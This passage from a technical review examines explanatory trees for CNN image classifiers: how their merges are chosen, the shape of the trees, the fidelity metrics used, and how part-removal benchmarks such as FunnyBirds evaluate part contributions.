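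Now suppose the merge gives both birds an estimate of 1.0 and leaves the gravel at −1. The total log-likelihood rises by 0.04, even though the estimates for both birds have become less accurate. The likelihood is higher when positive images score well above negative ones and about the same as each other. Adding a constant to every estimate would not change the likelihood. The algorithm uses the network's actual scores when it fits $\boldsymbol{\alpha}$ and $b$. A merge can therefore pass the test and still make the tree agree less with the network.

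### Picking the pair and stopping

Several merges usually pay at once. The algorithm picks the pair of nodes $v$ and $v'$ with the highest value of

$$\frac{\Delta \log E}{|\Omega_v| + |\Omega_{v'}|}$$

To get more reasonable clusters, Zhang and colleagues divide the gain from each merge, $\Delta \log E$, by the number of images in the merged group. This favours small groups. A merge of two single images with a gain of 0.90 has a value of 0.45, while a merge of two groups of 50 with a gain of 0.98 has a value of 0.0098. The pseudo-code in the published version uses only $\Delta \log E$, so a program that followed it literally would merge the two large groups first.

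With 1,000 images, the first step has 499,500 possible pairs. Zhang and colleagues note that a merge changes the estimates of only a few images, which makes each pair quick to evaluate. After a merge, only pairs that include the new node need newly fitted weights.

Merging stops when no pair has a positive $\Delta \log E$. Dividing by size affects the order of the merges but cannot turn a loss into a gain. Other methods that merge explanations leave the stopping point to a person or a separate criterion. *L2GTX* (2026), which explains classifiers of time series such as heartbeats, merges clusters by distance and has the user choose a percentile at which to cut the resulting tree. *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) proposes merging the two most similar explanations at each step, then selecting a version with the Bayesian information criterion,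 which favours a good fit and penalises complexity. In the explanatory tree, $\beta$ plays a similar role. A higher value would allow merges that worsen the fit more and leave fewer general modes, but the experiments use only one value.

The best merge under the objective may also differ from the one with the highest cosine similarity. Two rationales may differ mainly in their weights for the feet filter. If the feet are hidden in both photographs, this difference lowers the cosine similarity but hardly affects either score, so merging them may barely worsen the objective. Conversely, two nearly parallel rationales may produce a merged node that gives high scores to gravel. Images 1 and 2 in the example have the highest cosine similarity, but whether the real algorithm would merge them first also depends on the negative images.

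### How a new image moves down the tree

A new photograph starts at the root and moves at each step to the child whose weights have the highest cosine similarity with the photograph's rationale.

Suppose the root in the example has two children, the merged node for images 1 and 2 and the leaf for image 3, and a new photograph has the rationale (0.48, 0.80, 0.36). If the merged node has kept its head and torso weights, the photograph's similarity is 0.91 to the merged node and 0.77 to image 3. The photograph therefore goes to the merged node and then to image 2, to which its similarity is 0.93.

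If sparse selection has removed the torso, the merged node has a weight only for the head, and its similarity drops to 0.48. The photograph then goes to image 3 and ends at a leaf with a similarity of 0.77, although another leaf has a similarity of 0.93. Sparse selection can thus change the route as well as the explanation, and choosing each step by the similarity of the next node alone can miss the closest training image.

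At each node on the route, the procedure multiplies the node's weights by the new photograph's responses. Even at the leaf, these weights come from another photograph. The new photograph's own rationale is more specific than anything in the tree, and the procedure must compute it to find the route. The tree adds a comparison with other images, for example that the network treats this bird much like several hundred others.

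The descent also has no way to reject an image, so one with an unusual rationale still goes to the nearest child, however low the similarity. Reporting the similarity at each step would show readers when the match is poor.

### A bushy top and long chains

Zhang and colleagues report the average number of nodes in selected layers of the trees for VGG-16, counting the root as the first layer:

| Layer | ImageNet animals | VOC Part | CUB200-2011 |
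|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 4.8 | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| 5th | 31.6 | 25.7 | 32.0 |
| 10th | 69.1 | 59.0 | 64.0 |
| 50th | 236.5 | 219.5 | 230.0 |
| 100th | 402.1 | 361.5 | 430.0 |

Merging therefore stops with about four or five general modes per category. Zhang and colleagues find these modes the most interesting. The number of modes depends on $\beta$, so finding five for birds does not imply that VGG-16 has five ways of recognising a bird.

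Near the top, the trees branch almost as fast as possible. Each merge joins two nodes, so a node can split into at most two in the next layer down. The trees for the ImageNet animals average 4.8 nodes in the second layer, which allows at most 38.4 in the fifth, and they have 31.6 there.

Lower down, the trees grow very slowly. If the tree for CUB200-2011 had kept growing at the same pace as between the second and fifth layers, it would have passed 430 nodes in the tenth layer instead of reaching that number in the hundredth. Between the 50th and 100th layers, the trees gain only about three or four nodes per layer. To evaluate a layer, Zhang and colleagues connect the root directly to that layer's nodes, which covers all the images only if the counts include branches that have already ended. If they do, each split adds one node, so only three or four of the more than 200 nodes split from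 one layer to the next. Because that rate stays roughly steady over 50 layers, typically one half of each split goes on splitting and the other half is a single image.

Much of the tree therefore consists of long chains in which a large group merged with one image at a time. CUB200-2011 has 11,800 photographs, so at four new nodes per layer, separating even half of them would take more than a thousand further layers.

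The chains are hard to reconcile with the division by group size, which favours merging small groups with each other. Zhang and colleagues do not explain the chains. The objective does not discourage depth, because it penalises only the number of children of the root.

A hundred layers in the tree do not amount to a hundred levels of generality, because most successive nodes in a chain probably give nearly the same explanation. If 50 images share exactly the same rationale and a 51st joins them with a rationale at right angles to theirs, the group's old and new common directions have a cosine similarity of 0.9998. Successive nodes can differ more than this if the sparse selection changes. An image's depth also depends partly on when a group absorbed it, so two birds with similar rationales can be dozens of layers apart.

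### Groups of images, not parts within parts

The levels of the explanatory tree divide a set of photographs, although its name and the term "object parts" together suggest that they divide a bird into its parts. In the diagram by Zhang and colleagues, a node near the root stands for standing birds of various species, and a lower node stands for a single species in a particular pose. Every node uses the same table of part names. Further down the tree, the weights become more specific and more filters may reappear, but no node splits "head" into smaller parts, such as an eye and beak.

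The tree cannot break object parts into smaller patterns, such as the edges that make up an eye, because those patterns come from earlier convolutional layers and every node uses the same filters from the top one. Zhang and Zhu describe the tree as encoding decision modes in the fully connected layers. The same group's explanatory graphs do cover the earlier convolutional layers, and Zhang and colleagues regard the lower patterns in these graphs as components of the higher ones.

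Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, built a more general hierarchy of this sort. A connectome links the visual concepts that a network uses at different layers. For each category, the method takes 50 images and proceeds as follows:

1. At each chosen layer, divide the images into regions with similar features. The method works from the top layer down, so that smaller regions lie inside larger ones.
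2. Cluster similar regions from all the images. Each cluster is a concept, such as wheels.
3. Link concepts in different layers by measuring how often the earlier one supports the later one.

For the last step, Kowal and colleagues find the direction in the earlier layer's features that distinguishes a concept's regions from random images. For each region that belongs to the later concept, they then test whether a small change in that direction would bring the region's features closer to the later concept's centre. The weight of the link is the share of regions that pass this test. If 30 of 40 regions passed, the weight would be 0.75.

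In VGG-16's connectome for "tow truck", the concepts for wheels and patches of asphalt combine in the next layer into a concept for a wheel on the road. The networks in the study had up to about 20 concepts per layer, peaking 30–40% of the way through, and about two in the last layer, usually the object and its background. For the tow truck, the background concept includes roads and trees and strongly influences the score. The tree of part contributions has no category for such evidence, because every filter is labeled as an object part.

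To test the concepts, Kowal and colleagues suppressed one at random in each of four layers, and accuracy fell faster than when they suppressed random directions. Concepts with stronger links to the output also tended to produce higher total scores when the network received only their regions. The graphs depend on how the method chooses the number of regions, and users must decide which layers to include. A graph of four layers takes about 15 minutes to compute, and one of all layers takes about 36 hours.

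A link's weight shows how often one concept supports another, not how many points it adds to a score. A connectome can show what the network combined to detect the head, but it cannot replace a statement such as "the head contributed 1.4 of 2.2".

Hierarchies of parts often need a graph rather than a tree, since one part can belong to several wholes. *CFM* (2026), a model that links visual concepts to words, breaks concepts such as "motor car" into parts over several levels and allows a concept to have more than one parent. Naming is a weak point here too, since several descendants receive the same overly general name. In the explanatory tree, by contrast, each image belongs to only one group at every level. A photograph of a bird landing might resemble both the standing and the flying birds, but it can be grouped with only one of them.

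### Choices that shape the tree

The algorithm never undoes a merge, so an early mistake affects every group above it in the tree. Wu, Bien and Panigrahi (2025), in *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence*, warn that this greedy approach is highly sensitive to small changes in the data and makes it hard to tell real structure from chance patterns. They instead choose each merge at random, favouring closer pairs. In an example with 30 points in two real clusters, a randomised run still found both clusters but merged the points inside them in a different order. Over 100 runs, the estimated number of clusters was usually two.

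If explanatory trees behave similarly, the general modes near the root may be fairly stable while the order of images in the long chains is mostly accidental. Zhang and colleagues report no repeated runs, and their figures for CUB200-2011 come from a single tree because that dataset has only one category, "bird". Wu and colleagues also calculate a p-value for each merge, which measures the evidence that the two groups really differ. That test assumes normally distributed data with equal noise, which does not suit rationales that all have length 1. But it would still be possible to rebuild the tree with a few images left out and check whether the same general modes return.

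Another option is to fit the explanations together from the start. Ramamurthy, Vinzamuri and colleagues (2020), in *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations*, point out that explanations made independently may be inconsistent for similar examples, and that clustering them afterwards does not fix this. Gradients can be inconsistent in this way because two nearly identical photographs may activate different ReLUs. Their method fits a small linear model around each example and penalizes differences between the models' weights. At zero penalty, every example has its own explanation. As the penalty grows, explanations become identical and the examples join into groups, until one explanation covers the whole dataset. At every level, the method also fits the explanations to the original model's outputs.

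The explanatory tree falls between these two approaches. It computes all the gradients before clustering them, but refits the constant and the selection of filters to the network's scores after each merge. Its leaves hold the network's actual gradients, which a penalty that pulled the leaves together would change.

Each tree explains the score for only one category, but a network that chooses between "husky" and "wolf" compares two scores. A head filter might add 2 to the score for "husky" and 3 to the score for "wolf". The tree for "husky" would show that filter as evidence for "husky", even though it favours "wolf" in the comparison. In the experiments, Zhang and colleagues also trained a separate network for each category, so the trees for birds and cats describe different networks.

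Clustering only positive images matters most for the network's errors. If the network mistakes a photo of a toy kite for a bird, the descent through the tree still assigns the image to a group of real birds and explains its score with their weights. The network may have reached that score in a way that resembles no real bird's rationale. Clustering the rationales of false positives separately would show whether they have their own decision modes.

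## How closely the tree agrees with the network

Each merge replaces the rationales of individual images with a shared one, and sparse selection then drops some of the filters. To find out how much this changes the explanation, Zhang and colleagues compared their trees with retrained versions of AlexNet, VGG-M, VGG-S and VGG-16. They trained a separate network to distinguish each animal category from random images and built a tree for each network, giving 58 networks and 58 trees. VGG-16 covered the 30 ImageNet animals, the six VOC Part animals and the birds of CUB200-2011, which counted as one category. The other three covered only VOC Part and CUB200-2011.

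For each tree, the researchers asked how well the filters' contributions fit the network's own, how far its estimated scores were from the network's scores, and how well those estimates would classify images. For the CUB200-2011 birds, they also compared the parts' contributions with the effect of deleting each part. The main results are for the tree's second layer, which holds the four or five general modes just below the root:

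| Network and dataset | Fit of filter contributions | Error in the score | Network's accuracy | Second layer's accuracy | Leaves' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ImageNet animals | 0.23 | 0.052 | 96.7% | 94.4% | 87.8% |
| VGG-16, VOC Part | 0.22 | 0.052 | 95.4% | 94.2% | 88.2% |
| VGG-16, CUB200-2011 | 0.21 | 0.075 | 96.5% | 91.5% | 85.3% |
| VGG-M, VOC Part | 0.35 | 0.053 | 94.2% | 95.7% | 90.8% |
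| VGG-M, CUB200-2011 | 0.44 | 0.036 | 96.0% | 97.2% | 93.5% |
| VGG-S, VOC Part | 0.33 | 0.047 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 86.1% |
| VGG-S, CUB200-2011 | 0.40 | 0.045 | 95.8% | 95.4% | 88.8% |
| AlexNet, VOC Part | 0.37 | 0.055 | 93.9% | 90.7% | 84.1% |
| AlexNet, CUB200-2011 | 0.47 | 0.044 | 95.4% | 94.9% | 90.0% |

### Fit of the filter contributions

The benchmark for this measure is $\mathbf{t}_i = \mathbf{g}_i \circ \mathbf{x}_i$, the contributions that follow from the photograph's own rationale. The tree's contributions use the weights of a shared node instead. For filter $d$ and image $i$, the fit is

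$$\frac{\min\big(\hat\rho_i^{(d)},\, |t_i^{(d)}|\big)}{\max\big(\hat\rho_i^{(d)},\, |t_i^{(d)}|\big)}$$

where $\hat\rho$ is the size of the tree's contribution, or zero if it has the wrong sign. A filter scores 1 if the two contributions are equal and 0 if the tree has dropped the filter or reversed its effect. The published formula averages over images but does not show how to combine the filters. One could average their ratios or divide the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger ones.

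In the earlier example of three birds, the head and torso contributed 1.60 and 0.60 to image 1 at its leaf, and 1.41 and 0.71 at the merged node. Dividing the sum of each part's smaller value by the sum of each part's larger value gives a fit of 2.01/2.31, or 0.87. After sparse selection drops the torso, the fit falls to 1.41/2.20, or 0.64. Averaging the separate ratios for the head and torso would instead give 0.44.

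VGG-16's average fit of 0.23 at the second layer could arise in very different ways. The tree might perfectly describe the filters it keeps but drop filters that account for 77% of the total contribution. Or it might keep every filter but estimate each contribution at 23% of its true size. The average doesn't show which is the case.

It's also hard to say how low 0.23 is, because Zhang and colleagues don't report the fit of an uninformative explanation as a baseline. Suppose that four filters contribute 4, 2, 1 and 1. An explanation that assigned 2 to each of them would have a fit of 0.60, and one that reversed the contributions to 1, 1, 2 and 4 would still have a fit of 0.33. Real networks have hundreds of filters, some with negative contributions, so chance agreement could be much lower there.

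The fit at the leaves is 1.00 for every network and dataset because each leaf holds the photograph's own rationale, and the measure compares that rationale with itself. Elsewhere in the tree, the fit shows how far merging and sparse selection have moved an explanation from the leaf. It does not detect errors in the leaf itself, such as those from collapsing the grids of gradients, because they affect both sides of the comparison.

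The formulas for the fit and the error in the score also average over the training images used to build the tree. A new photograph has no leaf of its own, so its fit at the nearest leaf would normally be below 1. *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (2024) points out that an ordinary decision tree can match any classifier perfectly on a fixed dataset, by overfitting if necessary. Perfect agreement at the leaves is therefore not evidence that the tree has captured a general pattern.

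### Errors in the part contributions

For the part contributions, the benchmark comes from the network itself. Zhang and colleagues set the responses of all the filters with a given part name to zero and recorded how much the score fell. If $\varrho_m$ is the tree's contribution for part $m$ and $\varrho_m^*$ is the fall in the score, the error is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_I[\varrho_m - \varrho_m^*]}{\mathbb{E}_I[y]}$$

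An error of 0.01 means an average difference of 1% of a typical score. In the second layer, the errors are 0.028 for the breast, 0.013 for the nape, 0.005 for the tail and 0.004 for the forehead, and they average 0.013. The average falls to 0.009 by the 50th layer and is the same at the 100th. It is unclear from the published results which of the four networks these figures describe.

The formula for the part errors averages signed differences, so errors in opposite directions cancel. If the tree overstates the head's contribution by 2 points in one photograph and understates it by 2 in the next, the average error is zero, although both explanations are wrong. The formula for the error in the score uses absolute values. All 20 published part errors are positive, which could mean that the tree overestimates every part on average or that the researchers took absolute values at some stage but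 left them out of the printed formula.

The results also omit the size of each part's true contribution. An error of 0.004 for the forehead is small if the forehead contributes 20% of the score, but if it contributes 0.4%, an explanation that gave the forehead no credit would have the same error.

Wrong part names also go undetected in this test, because the same table of names determines which contributions the tree adds up and which filters the researchers delete.

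The published figures stop at the 100th layer and don't include the leaves. A leaf involves no merging or sparse selection, so its error would show how much of the disagreement comes from the gradients alone, which measure the effect of small changes rather than deletions.

Deletion may be a poor benchmark. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025) argues that setting a concept to zero may not remove it cleanly and can give the network inputs unlike any it receives in practice. In a network that uses ReLUs, it is common for a single filter to output zero, but it may be much less common for every breast filter to output zero while the rest of the bird is present.

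### Errors in the score

This measure is the average absolute difference between the tree's estimate $\hat h$ and the network's score $y$ on images of the category, divided by the range of scores across all training images:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{i \in \Omega^+}\big[\,|\hat h(\mathbf{x}_i) - y_i|\,\big]}{\max_{i \in \Omega} y_i - \min_{i \in \Omega} y_i}$$

In the second layer, the error lies between 0.036 and 0.075. A method could achieve an error this low without explaining anything about any particular image, because the numerator covers only images of the category, while the range in the denominator includes random images, whose scores are usually much lower. Suppose that the scores run from −10 to 10 and that the birds' scores are spread evenly between 6 and 10. A method that guessed 8 for every bird would miss by 1 point on average, for an error of 1/20, or 0.05, which would match most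 of the trees.

A tree node can come close to this guess by adjusting its constant. If a node dropped every filter, its best constant would be the average score of its images. The low errors therefore show that the totals are roughly right, even though the individual contributions fit poorly. Comparing these errors with those of the constant guess would show how much the filters add.

The error does not fall steadily with depth. For VGG-16 on CUB200-2011, it rises from 0.075 in the second layer to 0.101 in the tenth and is still 0.083 in the hundredth. Zhang and colleagues say that finer modes usually give lower errors but do not discuss this exception. The routing may be responsible, because an image goes to the node with the most similar weights, and that node's constant and filter selection may fit other images better.

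### Why the leaves classify worst

For training images of the category, the leaves reproduce the network's scores exactly, so their error is 0.00. But the leaves classify less accurately than the second layer in all nine rows of the table. On the ImageNet animals, VGG-16 gets 3.3% of answers wrong, the second layer 5.6% and the leaves 12.2%.

The error in the score covers only photographs in the category, while classification also requires the tree to give low scores to photographs outside it. No leaf represents these outside photographs, so the tree scores a picture of gravel with the weights and constant of the bird whose rationale is most similar.

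Image 1 in the earlier example has a rationale of (0.8, 0.6, 0) and a constant of zero. Suppose the gravel weakly excites the head and torso filters, with responses of 0.3 and 0.2, and the network gives it a score of −1. The leaf's estimate is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.36. If positive scores count as birds, the leaf misclassifies the gravel as a bird, even though it gives image 1 exactly the right score.

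Zhang and colleagues similarly explain that the method looks for modes common to one category and is not trained to separate that category from others. Kumar and Ahuja found the same weakness in several later methods. Concepts learned only from images of one category described images of other categories badly, which produced large errors in the scores.

The general modes do better partly because the merging objective takes random images into account. Merging raised accuracy on the ImageNet animals from 87.8% to 94.4%. Most of the gain came near the top of the tree, as accuracy was still only 89.0% at the fifth layer.

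Accuracy is still an indirect measure of agreement, because it compares the tree with the correct labels instead of the network's answers. The network has an error rate of 3.3% and the second layer has one of 5.6%, so they could disagree on anywhere from 2.3% to 8.9% of the images, depending on how often they make the same mistakes. VGG-M's trees are more accurate than the network, so they must sometimes disagree with it. *Faithful to What?* (2025) describes the opposite case, in which a simple model of insurance costs closely matched a network's predictions but did worse on the true costs.

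### Few modes or accurate contributions

The results for VGG-16 on the ImageNet animals show what a reader gains and loses by moving down the tree:

| Layer | Average number of nodes | Fit of filter contributions | Error in the score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 4.8 | 0.23 | 0.052 | 94.4% |
| 5th | 31.6 | 0.30 | 0.064 | 89.0% |
| 10th | 69.1 | 0.36 | 0.063 | 88.7% |
| 50th | 236.5 | 0.52 | 0.049 | 88.6% |
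| 100th | 402.1 | 0.65 | 0.034 | 88.7% |
| Leaves | one per image | 1.00 | 0.00 | 87.8% |

Five modes are few enough for a person to read, but they have the worst fit. Raising the fit to 0.65 takes about 400 modes, which is too many for a summary. The trade-off is worse for the birds of CUB200-2011, where 430 modes give VGG-16 a fit of only 0.37. That dataset puts 200 species into one category, so its images may have less in common. The fit also depends on the network, since AlexNet's tree for the same birds starts at 0.47 and reaches 0.66.

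Zhang and colleagues answer that general modes are meant to be compact, so some loss of fit is intentional. This is a reasonable defence if the dropped filters are minor. The researchers could support it by reporting the dropped filters' share of the total contribution, or by computing the fit for the remaining filters alone, but they do neither.

The small errors for object parts offer some support for the tree's part totals. Mistakes in individual filters may cancel when the tree adds up all the filters for a part such as the breast. If so, a pie chart of parts could be more accurate than the list of filters behind it. But mistakes in different photographs can also cancel in the published formula, and the results do not show which kind of cancellation explains the small errors. Until someone separates the two, the part totals are better supported than the filter list for a whole set of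 birds, but the explanation of a single bird remains doubtful.

Other methods suggest that explanations can be made compact with less loss of fidelity, at least by easier standards. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes logical rules extracted from the last-layer filters of networks such as VGG-16. One example is that an image is a bedroom if it contains a bed and a pillow but no sink. The rule sets can often shrink by more than 60% without losing accuracy or fidelity. Fidelity in rule extraction usually means predicting the same category as the network, which is easier than matching hundreds of contributions.

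Kumar and Ahuja varied the number of concepts in an explanation and measured how closely the explanation agreed with a network. With two of the methods they tested, agreement improved steadily as concepts were added and then levelled off, which suggests a natural number of concepts to show. With four others, it improved little or got worse on at least one measure. The explanatory tree's fit keeps rising down to the leaves, so it has no comparable stopping point.

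Zhang and colleagues acknowledge two limits. The tree omits minor filters, and filters match object parts only roughly. Only the omission lowers the measured fit. The rough matching affects none of the four measures, because three of them ignore part names and the fourth uses the same names for the tree and the network.

### What the experiments leave untested

All the agreement figures come from networks retrained with the filter loss. Zhang and colleagues did not test a tree on an original AlexNet or VGG network, or on any residual network. Every category tested is an animal, so the results do not cover rigid objects such as cars or chairs.

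Separating one animal from random images is also easier than choosing among many categories, so results from two-way tasks are a weak guide to larger ones. In *Language Model as Visual Explainer*, Yang and Wang (2024) compared ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, with a decision tree trained on its final layer. The tree was 1.0 percentage point less accurate with 10 categories, 11.5 points less with 100, and 6.3 points less with ImageNet's 1,000. Their tree did the classifying itself, so these losses may not carry over to an explanatory tree.

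The most serious omission is a baseline. A simple baseline would replace the tree with a single mode for the whole category. If one mode fits the contributions nearly as well as five, separating standing birds from flying ones adds little. A second baseline would shuffle each node's weights among its filters, refit the constant and measure the agreement again.

Kumar and Ahuja show why shuffling is worthwhile. They explained a ResNet-50 network with weighted sums of concepts, a form similar to the tree's decision modes. When they used the network's own final-layer weights, the explanation matched the network perfectly. When they replaced the concepts' importances with random numbers, the explanation still picked the network's top category for 97.5% of images. But the error in the full set of probabilities rose to 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1. The randomised explanation got a perfect score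 on an older measure, which doesn't depend on the importances.

The problem also affected real explanations. ICE, one of the seven methods in their benchmark, matched the network's top category for 98.9% of images but had a probability error of 0.63. A tree with 94.4% accuracy could therefore still have the wrong weights.

### Replications and tests of other trees

No independent group appears to have published a replication of the 2019 figures. D'Alessandro, Fraraccio and Gioffrè (2020) rebuilt the method as a student project, *neural networks project 2020*, using VGG-16 with a mask layer and photographs from VOC Part and CUB200-2011. Their project description gives no agreement figures. *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) replicates a different method, which uses decision trees to predict from a network's activations whether an image contains a feature.

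Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov (2024) ran the closest recent test of a tree on an ordinary VGG-16 network, in *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees*. Their network classified images into 16 ImageNet categories, including animals, school buses and speedboats. They kept its convolutional layers and trained a tree to replace the layers after them. Each decision node computes a weighted sum of a few of the 8,192 features from the last convolutional layer, then sends the image left or right depending on the sum's sign.

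The network misclassified 6.79% of test images. A tree with 39 nodes misclassified 7.90% and used 1,366 of the network's features, or 17%. A smaller tree, with one leaf per category, misclassified 9.56% and used 408 features. The larger tree and the network gave the same answer for almost every image. When the researchers removed all but the larger tree's 1,366 features from the network, its predictions stayed largely the same.

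This is stronger evidence of agreement than the accuracy of an explanatory tree, because it covers new images, several categories and a network without the filter loss. The trade-off is also much milder, since cutting the features by 70% added less than two percentage points of error. But this tree outputs a category and its features have no part names, so it cannot estimate how much a part such as the head contributed to a score.

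Agreement on categories also shows only that the two models' outputs match. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) describes a way to check the decision process as well, by comparing how the two models rank their features by importance. The 2019 experiments made a similar check when they measured the fit of filter contributions. The results were poor, but many later studies of surrogate models leave out this kind of check. *When a Relation Tells More Than a Concept* (2024) does include one. It masks the concepts used by a surrogate and tests whether the original network performs worse.

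Yang and Wang include the kind of baselines that the explanatory tree's evaluation lacks. In their trees, a language model proposes visual attributes for each category, such as a dog's wet nose, and example images link each attribute to the network's features. They compare their explanations with the full attribute tree, a random part of it, and the part that occurs most often. The last baseline amounts to giving the same explanation every time.

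Faithfulness was measured as the average distance between an image's features and the attributes in its explanation, where lower is better. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it was −1.19 for the tree method and −0.59 for the most common explanation. But the tree method had an advantage because it adjusts its trees to reduce this same distance. Being close to an attribute's example images also does not show that the attribute raised the network's score.

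The structure of such trees may also be unstable. *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* (2022), which discusses several surrogate trees for convolutional networks, identifies a problem with some learned trees: their structure changed with the number of training images. None of the four measures would detect this instability in an explanatory tree.

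## Experiments that remove, isolate or alter object parts

Zhang and colleagues checked their tree's part contributions by deleting filters inside the network. This test cannot detect a filter labelled with the wrong object part. Researchers can detect such errors by changing the image itself, for example by removing a bird's head, showing the network only the head, or replacing it with another bird's head.

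If the head contributed most to the score for "bird", removing it should lower the score more than removing the torso or the feet. An explanation that assigns 3 points to the head, 2 to the torso and 1 to the feet predicts the network's behaviour well if removing each part in turn lowers the score by 2.8, 2.1 and 0.9.

A failed prediction is harder to interpret. The score may barely change without the head because the torso alone is enough, even if the network normally uses both. The score may also fall sharply because a bird with a grey square in place of its head looks unlike anything in the training images.

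Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that standard networks, including VGG-16, had trouble recognising partly hidden objects even after training on many such images. The networks did much better once the researchers replaced the fully connected layers with a model that represents an object as an arrangement of parts and can discount the hidden ones. The explanatory tree represents those fully connected layers as adding up evidence from parts, and this result is a reason to doubt that they do so reliably when a part is missing.

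### Synthetic birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) avoids unnatural edits by using computer-generated birds. Each is a 3D model with a plain body and five removable parts: beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. The parts come in several designs, which allow 2,592 combinations, and 50 randomly chosen combinations serve as the species. To remove a beak, the software renders the scene again without it, showing the background behind the beak instead of a grey square.

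The researchers also trained the network on birds with missing parts by removing random parts from half of the 50,000 training images. If the remaining parts fit several species, the network learns to treat all those species as equally correct answers.

In this design, one part can still substitute for another. There are 54 combinations of tail and wings, so about two in five of the 50 species should have a unique combination. The network can identify those birds without the beak, so the score may hardly change when the beak is removed, even if the network uses the beak when it is present.

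The benchmark scores explanations in three ways. Completeness asks whether the parts that an explanation marks as important are enough to preserve the answer, whether removing them changes it, and whether the explanation avoids marking irrelevant parts. Contrastivity asks whether explanations for two different species point to the parts that belong to each. Correctness is closest to the tree's claims. It compares the importance that the explanation gives each part with the drop in the score when that part alone disappears:

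$$\mathrm{SD} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \rho_n$$

Here $N$ is the number of test images and $\rho_n$ is the Spearman correlation for image $n$, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for the same order. Suppose an explanation ranks the parts as beak, wings, eyes, tail, feet, and ordering them by the drops gives wings, beak, tail, eyes, feet. The correlation is 0.8, which gives a correctness score of 0.9. A random ranking would score about 0.5.

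Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method. Converted back to correlations, some of the correctness results are:

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Gradient times pixel value | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| RISE, which covers random areas | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.58 |

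Even the best of these methods only moderately predicted which part mattered most. The researchers conclude that the methods often find the important areas but cannot reliably measure how important each one is. BagNet, a network that classifies small patches of the image separately and combines the results, got the best overall score, 0.90 out of 1.

None of the 24 combinations is an explanatory tree. Grad-CAM is the most similar method, since both multiply a filter's responses by its averaged gradient. Grad-CAM's score of 0.50 on VGG-16 is therefore mildly encouraging for a tree built on that network, but its 0.10 on ResNet-50 suggests that the result depends heavily on the architecture. The correctness score compares only the order of the parts, so an explanation that gave the beak 90% of the credit could score the same as one that gave it 30%. The benchmark therefore does not test percentages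 like those in the tree's pie charts.

### A coding error that changed the ranking

The original results were particularly bad for ProtoPNet, a network that classifies an image by comparing its regions with stored examples from the training images. Its correctness score was 0.24, equivalent to a correlation of −0.52, which would mean it tended to rank the parts backwards.

Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024), in *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, traced this to an error in the benchmark's code. Fixing the error raised the score to 0.75, and also replacing ProtoPNet's rectangular boxes with the more detailed similarity maps they are drawn from raised it to 0.83. The highest correctness score in the original table was 0.79. By the benchmark's formula, ProtoPNet's overall score rises from 0.48 to about 0.69 with the boxes and 0.74 with the maps.

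The switch from boxes to maps also lowered three of the four completeness scores. Large boxes cover many parts, so they are unlikely to miss an important one. The same network can therefore score higher or lower depending on how its explanation is drawn.

A separate analysis by Hesse and colleagues is still evidence against ProtoPNet's boxes. Of 1,000 image regions that the network matched to a stored example, only 510 showed a bird part that also appeared in the example. Another 18.5% of the regions contained four or five different parts, too many to support a claim about a single part.

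Researchers still use the benchmark. *ProtoQuant* (2026) reports the best results among the ProtoPNet-type networks it compares, and *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) uses the benchmark to evaluate heat maps. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) compares part rankings using two other ways of removing a part: filling the gap from the surrounding pixels and covering it with background texture. Using two fillers helps separate the effect of losing the part from the effect of what replaced it.

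Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the cartoon birds don't fully represent natural images. Good results on them still need to be checked on photographs, but a method that fails on the cartoons is unlikely to be reliable on photographs either.

### Removing regions from real photographs

A photograph doesn't record what is behind a bird's head, so a researcher who removes the head has to fill the gap with something. In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) fine-tuned the network to make such edits familiar to it. They divided each ImageNet photograph into a 4 × 4 grid and blanked out one random square in half of the fine-tuning images. They then tested the network by blanking out each square in turn, and compared the drops in its score with each square's importance according to an explanation.

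For each photograph, the researchers blanked out the square whose loss hurt accuracy most. This cut VGG-16's accuracy by 35.2 percentage points before fine-tuning and by 25.8 points afterwards. Roughly a quarter of the apparent damage may therefore have occurred because the edits were unfamiliar to the network. Alternatively, the network may have learned to rely more on the other squares. Its outputs on ordinary photographs changed little, which makes a complete shift unlikely but doesn't rule out a partial one.

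Fine-tuning also changed which explanations looked best. Methods like Grad-CAM did best before fine-tuning, when the edits were unfamiliar, and a version of integrated gradients did best afterward. On ResNet-50, the best method that works with any network reached a correlation of only 0.25. BagNet reached 0.797, probably because blanking out one square has little effect on the evidence from patches elsewhere.

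The tree's formula includes a constant $b$, which comes from the network's biases and belongs to no part. When Hesse and colleagues removed batch normalisation and then the remaining biases from ResNet-50, the scores of almost all the explanation methods improved. Leaving $b$ unassigned may therefore be one reason why contributions fail to predict the effects of removing parts.

The grid's drawback is that a square may contain half a head and some of the branch behind it. Cutting along the outline of the head would be more precise, but the hole would be head-shaped, and the network could use that outline to recognise the bird. Blank squares at random positions don't reveal the head's shape. Removing parts from photographs can therefore either follow their outlines or avoid revealing their shape, and only rendered scenes like those in FunnyBirds allow both.

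### Responses that depend on pixels elsewhere

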